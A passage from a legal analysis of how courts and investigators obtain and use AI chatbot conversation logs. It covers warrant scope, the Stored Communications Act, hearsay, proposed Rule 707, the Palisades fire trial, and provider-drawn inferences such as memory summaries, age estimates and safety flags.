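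| What the demand asks for | Number of chats | Evidence it would find | What else it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The March 10 conversation about accelerants | 1 | One of the four relevant chats | Little, unless the owner changed the subject |
| All conversations in March | About 150 | All four | Nearly everything the owner asked that month, perhaps about a sick child or a meeting with a lawyer |
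| The whole account | About 5,500 | All four, and possibly signs of older money problems | Three years of private questions, with any uploaded files and details about other people |

The employee's statement clearly supports the first demand. But the police would miss the other three chats, one of which might show that the owner asked about fire insurance for an innocent reason. The second demand is easier to defend than it looks, since people often plan a crime beforehand and worry about it afterward. But the police would still receive about 146 irrelevant chats. The third demand would increase that number to nearly 5,500, and nothing the employee said suggests that a conversation from two years earlier had anything to do with the fire.

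A better warrant would limit the request by both date and subject. It could ask for conversations between March 1 and March 31 about fires, the restaurant's insurance or its finances. If the police found evidence of a longer plan, they could ask the judge for a warrant covering earlier months.

Courts have said similar things about social media. In *United States v. Blake* (2017), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, criticized warrants that demanded virtually every kind of data in a Facebook account. It said the government should have asked only for data from the period of the suspected crime, and could have limited its request for private messages to those exchanged with particular people. The court still allowed the evidence because the agents had relied on the warrants in good faith.

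The last suggestion does not help with an ordinary chatbot account, where every conversation is with the same model. Demands for chat logs therefore have to be narrowed more by date and subject.

### How can a judge narrow a demand?

Dates are the simplest limit because a company can apply them without reading anything. But some users return to the same conversation for months, so an order should specify whether it covers only the messages from the chosen period or the whole of any conversation that includes such a message.

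Applying a subject limit requires searching the contents of the chats. Keyword searches are easy to run but unreliable. The restaurant owner might have written "the place" and "the policy" without ever mentioning a fire. A classifier may catch such a chat, but it will also make mistakes. In criminal cases, federal warrants for online accounts often direct the provider to hand over everything and let the agents sort through it afterward. The subject limit then controls what the agents may keep, but they have already seen the rest. A judge could instead have the provider or a separate team of officers do the sorting. In *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), a civil case about a weight-loss app, a magistrate judge in New York required search terms because the full set of users' chats would have revealed a lot of personal information unrelated to the claims.

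Sampling works for questions about how a product behaves, and the sample size needed depends on how rare the behavior is. If 0.001% of chats reproduce an article, a random sample of 20 million should contain about 200 examples, enough to estimate the true rate with a margin of error of about 14%. A sample of 2 million would contain only about 20, and the margin would grow to about 44%. The publishers therefore had a reason to want millions of chats, at least if the lower of their expert's estimates was right. But sampling would not help anyone find out what one restaurant owner asked in March.

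A judge can also read the material first and hand over only what is relevant, as Judge Sciarrino planned to do with the Brooklyn Bridge tweets. At two minutes per chat, the restaurant owner's March conversations would take about five hours to review. The whole account would take more than 180 hours, so a judge would probably have to appoint someone to help, and 20 million chats would be too many to read this way.

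Protective orders limit who may see the chats and how they may be used, and can require recipients to destroy them when the case ends. The Second Circuit warned in *Rajaratnam* that such an order was not enough on its own, because it would not prevent the initial disclosure to the other side.

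## What changes when the model wrote part of the record?

A tweet normally has one author, so when a prosecutor read Malcolm Harris's tweets aloud in court, nobody had to ask which sentences were his. A chat log alternates between the user's prompts and the model's outputs, and the outputs are often longer. Anyone who obtains the log therefore gets a lot of text that the user did not write and may not have believed.

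### Are outputs "contents"?

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) protects contents much more strongly than records. If outputs were only records, the SCA would let an AI company give them to a private litigant without the user's consent, and the government could demand them with a 2703(d) order.

Pfefferkorn argues that outputs are contents, just as prompts are, because a response, whether text, an image or a video, is "straightforwardly" information about the substance or meaning of an electronic communication. One reason is that the company's server transmits the reply to the user, which makes it a communication in its own right. A reply also tends to reveal the prompt. If a model writes "I'm sorry your husband hit you", the reader knows roughly what the user typed.

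The rules for remote computing services (RCS) support her. They protect both what a customer sends to the provider and communications "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent. The U.S. Code uses this phrase in both the ban on voluntary disclosure and the section on government demands. In the payroll example, the phrase covers the pay figures the processor's computer calculated as well as the hours the business sent in.

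It probably doesn't matter that a model adds far more than a payroll program does, as when someone types "write me a ghost story" and gets 2,000 words back. The statute sets no minimum for how much of the result must come from the customer. The condition that the company hold the material "solely" for the customer is a bigger obstacle, because a company that trains on its chats may fail it for both prompts and outputs. The argument also assumes that the SCA covers the company, which Judge Corley found OpenAI had not shown for ChatGPT.

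#### The company's own product

The counter-argument is that an output belongs to the company because the company built and ran the model. The bank in *Miller* also prepared its customer's statements, and the Supreme Court treated them as the bank's business records. On this view, an AI company could release the model's outputs to anyone outside government.

This argument is circular, because the permission to release records expressly excludes protected contents, and a text can have contents no matter who produced it. The claim of ownership is also doubtful, because OpenAI assigned all its rights in the output to users in its 2023 terms of use.

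The argument would also have the odd result that a company could disclose a reply repeating a user's medical history, even though the SCA forbade it to disclose the prompt where the user described that history. It is much stronger for material that reveals nothing about what anyone typed, such as a count of how often a model reproduced a particular article.

In *Chatrie*, a Fourth Amendment case, the Supreme Court protected location entries that Google's software had generated, so a user does not lose constitutional protection merely because a machine wrote the record. But the majority stressed that users treated those entries as their own. That description fits a cover letter that a user asked for and kept better than it fits a reply the user never finished reading.

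### Who can consent for the output?

The user is the originator of each prompt and the addressee of each output, so the user's consent can cover the whole conversation under the SCA's consent exception.

Someone who receives a direct message on Twitter can consent to its disclosure even if the sender objects. An ordinary AI chat is a simpler case because the model's output has no human sender whose confidence the user might betray.

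Whether the company could consent instead is less clear. If the output is the company's own message, the company is its originator and may consent to disclosing it. If the company is also the intended recipient of every prompt, as the argument goes, it could disclose any conversation on its own authority.

A court could avoid this by treating the company as a processor working for the user, which fits the RCS rules better. Those rules describe the material as held "on behalf of" the customer, and the consent exception names the subscriber to an RCS but not the provider.

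A user may also consent to disclosing only one side of a conversation. Suppose someone posts on Twitter a comic poem that a chatbot wrote about a bad breakup. Under *Hunter*, the user has consented to disclosure of the poem. But the prompt, which the user has not published, may contain the former partner's name and a page of private complaints.

### Is the log genuine?

Before a jury can consider a chat log, the lawyer offering it must authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the lawyer says it is. The standard is low. The company can certify that its systems produced the record, or an agent can testify about copying it from a phone.

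Showing who typed the prompts can take more work. Account records can help, as with Harris's tweets, but they may not distinguish between two people who share a laptop.

Authentication does not show that an output is correct. A certificate can establish that ChatGPT generated a sentence about negligence law, but the sentence may still be wrong. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) makes this distinction for AI evidence in general. Furman is a federal judge who chairs the committee, which drafts the federal evidence rules.

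The committee has also drafted a rule, 901(c), for items that a party says were fabricated with AI. That party would first need evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. The rule could cover a forged screenshot of a conversation, but it should not cover a genuine chat log, even though an AI model wrote half of it, because the log is presented as what it is.

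The committee has not formally proposed the rule, partly because such disputes still seem rare. Only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

### Whose statement is it?

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a lawyer offers as proof of what it says. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot question the person who made it. This rule does not stop a lawyer from using an opponent's own words against them. Prosecutors could therefore use Harris's tweet that the police "didn't lead us onto the bridge", and they can use a defendant's prompts the same way.

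This works in only one direction, so a defendant who typed "I was at home all night" cannot normally offer that prompt to prove it. A prompt written by a witness or a victim also needs some exception to the hearsay rule. Many prompts raise no hearsay problem because they don't assert anything. If someone asks a chatbot how to get soot out of a jacket, the prompt is useful as evidence that the person asked the question.

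The model's output is not the user's statement. The hearsay rule probably does not apply to it, since the rule concerns what people say. Furman's practical reason is that cross-examination is the solution to hearsay, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

A lawyer can attribute an output to the user only if the user adopted it, meaning they showed that they accepted it as true. A user who replies "yes, that's exactly what I did" has adopted the output, and someone who pastes it into a signed letter usually has too. Continuing the conversation is much weaker evidence of adoption. Courts sometimes treat silence as agreement when an innocent person would naturally have denied an accusation, but people have little reason to argue with a chatbot in private.

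Lawyers can also offer an output to prove something other than that its contents are true. For example, a reply containing a warning that a mixture gives off toxic gas helps to prove that the user had seen the warning, whether or not it was accurate.

### Where does Rule 707 stand?

The reliability of an output matters most when a lawyer offers it as a correct answer. Suppose prosecutors wanted to show a jury chatbot output stating that the burn pattern in a photograph proves someone used an accelerant. A human expert who gave that opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods. It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies if they offer the output without an expert. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the same requirements to the output.

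The rule is still only a draft. Its history so far comes mostly from the committee's report and a timeline by the law firm Proskauer:

- **June 2025:** The Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting committees, approved the proposal for public comment.
- **February 2026:** The comment period closed. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.
- **May 2026:** The drafting committee changed the term to "artificial intelligence", required notice to the other side, and made an expert necessary except in exceptional circumstances. It decided not to put this version forward yet.
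- **June 2026:** The Standing Committee sent the proposal back for more study.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The drafting committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether it needed the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

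The delay makes little difference to most chat logs, because Rule 707 would apply to a model's output only if a lawyer offered it without an expert and a human giving the same evidence would have to testify as an expert. In the restaurant fire example from the previous section, the rules would work roughly as follows.

| What a lawyer offers | What it would help to prove | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
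| The owner's prompt "I was the last to leave", offered by prosecutors | He was the last to leave | His own statement, so the hearsay rule does not exclude it |
| The owner's prompt "I left before anyone else", offered by his own lawyer | He left early | Hearsay, unless an exception applies |
| An output stating that a burn pattern shows an accelerant | Someone used an accelerant | Rule 707 would apply if no expert testified |
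| An output explaining how investigators detect accelerants | The owner had read about detection | Outside Rule 707, because the accuracy of the explanation doesn't matter |
| An output accusing the owner of planning a fire | He planned one | Not his statement unless he adopted it, and very weak evidence otherwise |

### How does half a conversation mislead?

Suppose the owner asks a chatbot which kitchen fires investigators usually treat as accidents. The model replies, "I can't help you burn down your restaurant for the insurance money." The owner writes back that his insurer has asked him for a safety plan.

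The model's reply included a guess about the user's purpose, which he then corrected. A jury that saw only that reply would probably think he had asked for help with arson.

Suppose he had instead replied, "OK, but would the fryer work?" On its own, this prompt could be about a broken appliance, but it looks much worse after the model's refusal. Leaving out the output can therefore make a guilty person look innocent, and leaving out the prompt can do the opposite.

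Even a complete prompt is often weaker evidence of belief than a tweet. Some tweets are jokes or quotations, but people who tweet are usually speaking as themselves to other people. A prompt is often an instruction, and the words in it may be someone else's. A novelist might type "I poured the gasoline by the back door" and ask for the next paragraph. Someone who has received a threatening letter might paste it in and ask what to do, which puts the threat on the user's side of the log.

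People also type things to see what the model will do. The lawyers in *Tremblay* wrote prompts to test ChatGPT before suing OpenAI, and other users make forbidden requests because they are curious whether the model will refuse. Some chatbots suggest follow-up questions that the user can click, so the user may not have written even the prompt.

In other ways, a prompt can be better evidence than a post. The user has no audience to impress, and a question can show what someone knew or worried about at a particular time. How useful a prompt is depends on what the lawyer wants to prove. The Sherlock Holmes prompt in the Homeland Security case revealed nothing about what the suspect believed, but it gave the agents a way to find his account.

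### ChatGPT in the Palisades fire trials

Federal prosecutors relied heavily on Jonathan Rinderknecht's chats with ChatGPT in their case against him. They accused him of starting a brush fire in Los Angeles on January 1, 2025, which smoldered and became the Palisades Fire six days later. That fire killed 12 people. California Insider's *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind* reports that the digital evidence included material from more than 8,000 interactions with ChatGPT, which prosecutors used to argue that he wanted "revenge against society".

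At the first trial, in June 2026, the jury heard about several kinds of exchange.

Months before the Los Angeles fire, the suspect had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for images of a city in flames and floods. When ChatGPT replied that the scenery was too violent, he cursed at it, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026). The jury needed ChatGPT's replies to understand what he was angry about. The images need more careful interpretation because an image model adds details that the user never requested, so his prompts are better evidence of what he wanted to see.

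Fox News' *Palisades arson trial begins* reported that prosecutors also showed screenshots in which he asked about cigarettes and fires. The Congressional Research Service quotes the question from the charging documents as "Are you at fault if a fire is [lit] because of your cigarettes." Someone who had accidentally dropped a cigarette might ask that, but so might an arsonist preparing an innocent explanation. If ChatGPT had answered yes, its answer would not have been evidence that he was legally at fault.

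The question about deleting evidence is easier to interpret. According to ABC7's *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (2026), an agent from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives testified that shortly after investigators served a search warrant, the suspect asked ChatGPT how to delete all video messages from iCloud. The timing made the question significant, and the prosecutors did not need to rely on ChatGPT's reply. The suspect might still have had another reason to delete the messages.

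Other chats were more personal. TechSpot (2026) reported that he was said to have used ChatGPT like a diary, and *Prosecutors used ChatGPT logs as evidence in the Palisades fire trial* reports that he asked it, "Why am I so angry all the time?" The question may support a claim about his mood, but many angry people ask similar questions and never start a fire. An expert witness told the jury that his behavior matched that of someone seeking "societal revenge". Because this opinion came from a person rather than a chatbot, the defense could cross-examine the expert.

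The first trial ended in a mistrial on June 26, with ten of the 12 jurors favoring acquittal, according to Claims Journal's *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn’t Guilty* (2026). Firehouse's *Mistrial in Palisades Wildfire Case was Correct, Los Angeles Firefighter Says* reported that one juror later criticized the prosecutors' focus on the defendant's ChatGPT history and said she used ChatGPT herself. She also doubted the prosecutors' theory that the first fire had smoldered for days, so the chats were not her only reason for doubt.

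In November, a jury at the retrial found him guilty of arson, according to Scripps News' *Man accused of sparking deadly Palisades Fire found guilty of arson* (2026). The charges in the original indictment carried five to 45 years in prison, according to the Justice Department (2025). Prosecutors also had location data from his phone, camera footage and witnesses, so the verdict does not show that the chats persuaded the second jury.

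### Why produce whole conversations?

A lawyer on either side can pick a few interactions out of thousands to suggest almost any mood, and the other side needs enough of the surrounding text to challenge the selection. This is a reason to produce each relevant conversation in full, but not the whole account. If four of the restaurant owner's chats concern the fire, the police need those four in full, including the model's outputs and any files he uploaded.

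Under Federal Rule of Evidence 106, if one side introduces part of a statement at trial, the other can require the introduction of any other part that the jury should in fairness consider at the same time, even over a hearsay objection. A judge might question whether an output counts as part of the user's statement. The better answer is that it does, because the prompts and outputs form one exchange and the jury needs the output to understand what the user meant.

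The rule does not help if nobody obtained the missing half of the conversation. A lawyer who has only one person's Twitter messages may be able to get the replies from the other person. A chatbot's replies may exist only in the user's account and the company's files. Retyping the prompt is not a reliable way to recover them, because models often answer the same question differently and companies replace old models.

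A complete copy should also show how the user changed the conversation. Many chatbots let users edit a prompt or ask for another answer, so one question may have several answers. If the user rejected the first answer and copied the second into an email, a log with only the first could mislead. The date, the name of the model and any standing instructions from the user can help an expert explain an odd answer.

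Disclosure of long conversations may need limits, because a user might ask about a fire, a pregnancy and a tax debt in the same chat. A judge could let the lawyers on both sides see the full conversation under a protective order and show the jury a shorter version with each omission marked. The lawyers could object if an omission changed the meaning, and the jury would not see unrelated private details such as the pregnancy.

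## What changes when the provider has drawn conclusions about the user?

A chatbot addresses its replies to the user, but the AI company may also hold conclusions it has drawn about the user, such as an estimated age or a warning that a conversation broke the rules. The user may never have seen these conclusions, and they may be wrong.

### What do the companies keep?

ChatGPT learns a user's interests and preferences from past conversations, according to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work?*. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process called "dreaming" that picks out useful information from the chat history. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI calls this a "high-level view" that may leave out details the system can still use.

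Deleting a chat doesn't remove the memories saved from it, and neither does turning off the memory feature. Someone who deletes a conversation about a pregnancy could leave behind a saved memory such as "is expecting a baby in May".

OpenAI also predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the signals as the account's age, the hours when the person is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave, and its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the person talks about. The account settings show the resulting category, so OpenAI must store at least that. OpenAI does not specify how long it keeps the prediction or whether it keeps an underlying score.

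Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company normally erases a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. If its automated systems flag the chat as breaking its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the chat's "trust and safety classification scores" for up to seven. The same limits apply to business customers. A score could therefore remain for five years after Anthropic has erased the chat that would explain it.

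These policies do not establish whether the companies keep some other kinds of inferred data:

- Employees who review flagged chats probably record what they decided and why.
- OpenAI promises not to show ads to accounts in its teen version, so other users may see them. A company that matches ads to its users needs some guess about their interests.
- Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and the user may see only a summary of it. That reasoning could include guesses about the user. Anthropic's rule for flagged chats covers "inputs and outputs" but does not specify whether hidden reasoning is an output.

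Twitter also guessed its users' interests, gender and age range so that advertisers could choose an audience. In his WikiLeaks opinion, O'Grady noted that some businesses use IP addresses to estimate where their users are, presumably for marketing. So the difference between Twitter and an AI company is partly one of degree. But Twitter could learn a lot from public tweets and lists of followed accounts, while an AI company can base its guesses on questions people ask in private.

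### What were Twitter's "notes"?

The last item in the WikiLeaks order was "correspondence and notes of records related to the account(s)". Magistrate Judge Buchanan of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia inserted "[Twitter's]" before this phrase in her opinion, so she evidently thought it meant the company's own correspondence and notes. She held that these were non-content records, which the government could demand without a warrant.

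A prosecutor could put the same words in an order to an AI company and argue that they cover memory summaries, safety flags and reviewers' notes. Flags may fit even better under another item in the Twitter order, "non-content information associated with the contents of any communication", because a flag is information the company has attached to a chat.

Buchanan's ruling gives this argument little support. She dealt with the notes in one sentence while deciding whether the users had standing. Both sides accepted that the order sought only records, so nobody argued that a note might reveal a message's contents. She also wrote that the order did not demand the contents of any communication. On that reading, if a Twitter employee had summarized a user's direct messages in a note, the order would not have reached the summary.

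### Is a conclusion "contents"?

Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA), information about the meaning of a communication counts as contents, no matter who wrote the information or how short it is. A memory that reads "is getting divorced and worried about custody" conveys the meaning of the user's chats, so it should qualify too.

A memory summary also fits the rules for remote computing services, because the company creates it by processing the customer's chats, mainly to give that customer better answers. Using the summary for training or advertising would raise the same "solely" problem as using the chats themselves.

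Safety flags are harder to classify. In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that "contents" means the message a person intended to convey, as opposed to automatically generated information about the message's characteristics. The case concerned Facebook users' ID numbers and the addresses of the pages they were viewing. A flag that reads "policy violation, level 2" resembles automatically generated information, but one that reads "self-harm" does not, because it reveals what the user was writing about. The court thought that a web address containing someone's search terms might be contents.

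Even a flag that counts as contents may not receive the SCA's full protection. A company creates safety flags largely for its own purposes, so it may not hold them "solely" for the customer. The SCA lets providers give private parties any records except contents covered by its ban on disclosure. A company could argue that a flag falls outside that ban and that it may therefore give the flag to a civil litigant.

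An age estimate is more likely to be a record. It describes the account holder, much as a name does, and knowing that a user is under 18 reveals almost nothing about what the user typed. This is true even if the provider based the estimate partly on the topics of the chats. But age is not on the SCA's list of basic subscriber records, so the government should need a 2703(d) order to get it, not just a subpoena.

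The categories in OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* don't settle whether a provider's conclusions about a user are content or non-content data. The document gives names, email addresses, payment information and transaction history as examples of non-content data. Its examples of content are text and files that go into or come out of OpenAI's services. Neither list mentions memories, age estimates or flags.

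Whether inferred data counts as content matters because OpenAI accepts a subpoena or court order for anything it does not count as content (OpenAI, 2025). The request totals in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* do not show whether any requests sought inferred data.

### Could a record reveal a private chat?

Suppose prosecutors get a 2703(d) order for the date, time and category of every safety flag on an account, and the company's response includes the entry "self-harm, March 3, 1:40 a.m." The prosecutors now know the subject of a private conversation without having shown probable cause. If the company also treated memory summaries and advertising interests as records, prosecutors could learn the substance of years of chats without reading the chats themselves.

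A defendant might have trouble keeping the flag out of a trial. Perkins Coie points out that the SCA has no suppression mechanism, so a court would not exclude the flag just because prosecutors had used the wrong legal instrument to get it. The defendant would have to show that the prosecutors had also violated the Constitution.

The SCA's definition of contents answers this worry well. If someone can learn from a record what the user said, the record is contents, whatever the company calls it. Otherwise a provider could remove the protection from all the messages it stores by having software summarize them.

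This test needs a limit, because almost any record hints at what someone was doing. The WikiLeaks order required disclosure of the volume of data each user transferred, which might show whether someone had sent a video or a sentence. A sensible rule would cover information that comes from analyzing the user's words and reveals something about those words. A "self-harm" flag meets both conditions. An age estimate may meet only the first, and the volume of data meets neither.

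Stanford CIS sees signs that federal policy is to get a warrant for AI user data, but investigators are free to change that practice. An AI company that wanted to protect its users could treat everything it derives from the text of a chat as content and insist on a warrant.

### Does an inference escape the Fourth Amendment?

The WikiLeaks users argued that their IP addresses, "paired with inferences", were "intensely revealing" about the inside of their homes. Buchanan rejected that description. District Judge O'Grady added that he had found no case suggesting that the government would infringe a protected interest by combining IP addresses with other records.

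The Supreme Court took a different view of inferences in *Carpenter*. The government argued that its cellphone records were too imprecise to matter. The records placed Timothy Carpenter only within a wedge-shaped area of one-eighth to four square miles, so they could not show on their own that he was at the scene of a robbery. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the Court had already rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search" (FindLaw, *Carpenter v. United States*). He also pointed out that prosecutors had been confident enough in the records to tell the jury that Carpenter was "right where the . . . robbery was".

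The phrase comes from *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which agents measured the heat coming from a house and inferred that someone was growing marijuana under lamps inside. The Court held that this was a search even though the device detected only heat.

The Fourth Circuit, whose rulings bind the court that issued the Twitter order, has since applied *Carpenter* to a Baltimore police program that photographed much of the city from the air for about 12 hours a day. People appeared in the images only as dots, so the police had to combine the images with other information to identify them. The court held in 2021 that the program violated the Fourth Amendment.

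These cases weaken the two judges' answers, but they do not make every inference a search. *Carpenter* left the older rule on dialed phone numbers in place and did not address business records that reveal location only incidentally. Buchanan's answer also depended partly on how imprecise IP addresses are.

#### When the company draws the inference

In *Kyllo* and *Carpenter*, investigators collected raw data and drew their own conclusions from it. When prosecutors ask an AI company for a safety flag, the company has already drawn a conclusion about the user.

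O'Grady's opinion suggests how the government might respond. He wrote that if Twitter chose to record IP addresses, the company, not the government, caused any harm to privacy. He cited *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), in which employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could examine what the employees had already uncovered. An AI company's software likewise reads a chat and flags it without a police request.

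The comparison is weak if the government compels the disclosure, because the delivery workers contacted the agents themselves, while a 2703(d) order requires the company to report what it found. If the Fourth Amendment protects a prompt, as *Chatrie* suggests it should, it would be odd to let the government demand the company's one-line description of that prompt instead.

The user's claim may also depend on whether the user can see the conclusion. In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court described Google's Location History as "more the individual's own" than cell-tower records, which most people don't know exist. A memory summary that the user can read and change resembles Location History, while a hidden safety flag is closer to a cell-tower record.

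But the Court had protected the tower records too, because they revealed so much. A user could make the same argument about a hidden profile built from years of chats, though it would be weaker for a single flag that does not name a subject.

### How often are the conclusions wrong?

Windows Report gives OpenAI's own figures for how well ChatGPT's memory works.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
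| Factual recall | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Long-term accuracy | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large improvements, but ChatGPT still falls short on about a quarter of the long-term test. False memories are a worse problem for a court than missing ones, but this figure doesn't measure how many of its memories are false, because a system can also fail by forgetting something or not using it.

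Models are also good at guessing things that people never state. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best, GPT-4, guessed traits such as age, location and income correctly about 85% of the time. Human labelers determined the correct answers partly by reading the same comments, so some of those answers may also have been wrong. Lermen and colleagues' 2026 experiments on identifying people from their writing suggest that newer models may do better.

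OpenAI acknowledges that its age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate in its guide for users. Even a fairly accurate system could be wrong about many of the people it identifies as minors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18 and the system is right about 90% of both minors and adults. It would correctly identify 90 minors but also misidentify 90 adults as minors, so half of the people it identified as minors would be adults.

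The problem is worse for safety flags, because serious violations are probably rare. If one chat in 1,000 breaks a rule, and a system catches 99% of violations while wrongly flagging 1% of the other chats, only about 9% of its flags will be correct. Such a system may still be useful to a company that has people check the flags, but an unchecked flag would be poor evidence against anyone.

How much the errors matter depends on what a lawyer wants to prove. A family suing an AI company might use an age estimate to show that the company had reason to think their child was a minor. Even a wrong estimate would help to prove that. A prosecutor who wanted to prove a defendant's real age should use a birth certificate.

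### Can users see or correct them?

In March 2022, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a formal opinion on whether people can find out what companies have inferred about them. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives the state's residents a right to know what personal information a business holds about them. Bonta concluded that this includes inferences the business generated itself, if two conditions are met:

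1. The business drew the inference from the kinds of information listed in the statute. It can count even if the underlying facts were public.
2. The business used the inference to create a profile of the person's characteristics, such as preferences, behavior or attitudes.

He said an inference would not count if, for example, a business worked out a customer's nine-digit zip code to deliver a package. He also concluded that a business need not reveal trade secrets, such as the algorithm it used to draw its inferences, but can't withhold the inferences just by asserting that they are secret.

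Under this opinion, a Californian could probably ask an AI company for its memory summaries, advertising interests and age estimate. Access to a safety score for a single chat is less certain, because the company might say it was checking the conversation rather than profiling the person. Courts give such opinions weight but do not have to follow them. The opinion also does not affect how the SCA classifies the data, since "personal information" under the California law can include both contents and records.

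Since 2023, Californians have also been able to ask businesses to correct inaccurate personal information. Their right to deletion is narrower because it covers information a business collected "from" them, which may not include conclusions the business reached itself.

OpenAI lets users challenge some of its conclusions about them. An adult whom ChatGPT has moved to the teen version can verify their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI stops predicting the user's age. But Persona sends OpenAI the user's date of birth or an age estimate. To correct a vague guess, the user may therefore have to give OpenAI a precise fact that investigators could also demand.

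Users have much less control over safety checks. Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not stop OpenAI from using context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Users also can't dispute a flag they don't know exists.

### What could one account contain?

Suppose a 34-year-old high school teacher is up late commenting on a student's short story, in which a character takes an overdose. The teacher pastes the story into a chatbot. The following table applies if the SCA covers the AI company.

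| Record | Who produced it? | Did the teacher see it? | Nearest Twitter equivalent | Likely legal class | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: "Is this scene believable?", followed by the story | The teacher, though the student wrote the story | Yes | A direct message, or a draft never sent | Contents | A reader may think the story is about the teacher |
| Output: "If you're thinking of hurting yourself, please call a crisis line" | The model | Yes | None, though a direct message received is closest | Contents | The model misunderstood the request |
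| Memory summary: "Is in high school and thinks about overdoses" | The model | Only if the teacher checked | A list of guessed interests | Contents | It confuses the teacher with the student and the character |
| Age estimate: under 18 | The company's software | The category, in the settings | A guessed age range for advertising | Non-content record | School topics make an adult look younger |
| Safety flag: "self-harm" | The company's software, perhaps with a reviewer | Probably not | An internal note that a post broke the rules | Disputed, but probably contents because it names the subject | It mistakes a topic for an intention |
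| Login record: 1:40 a.m., from a home IP address | The company's servers | Perhaps | The connection records in the WikiLeaks order | Non-content record | Someone else in the home may have been using the account |

If a court treated the flag as a record, prosecutors could get the last three rows with a 2703(d) order. Those rows would appear to show a minor who was awake in the middle of the night and considering self-harm. The prompt would correct that impression, but it is contents, so prosecutors would normally need a warrant to read it. With only the order, which is easier to get than a warrant, they would have the least reliable part of the account without the part that explains it. Under retention rules like Anthropic's, the company might eventually erase the prompt and keep only the score, and then prosecutors could not recover the explanation even with a warrant.
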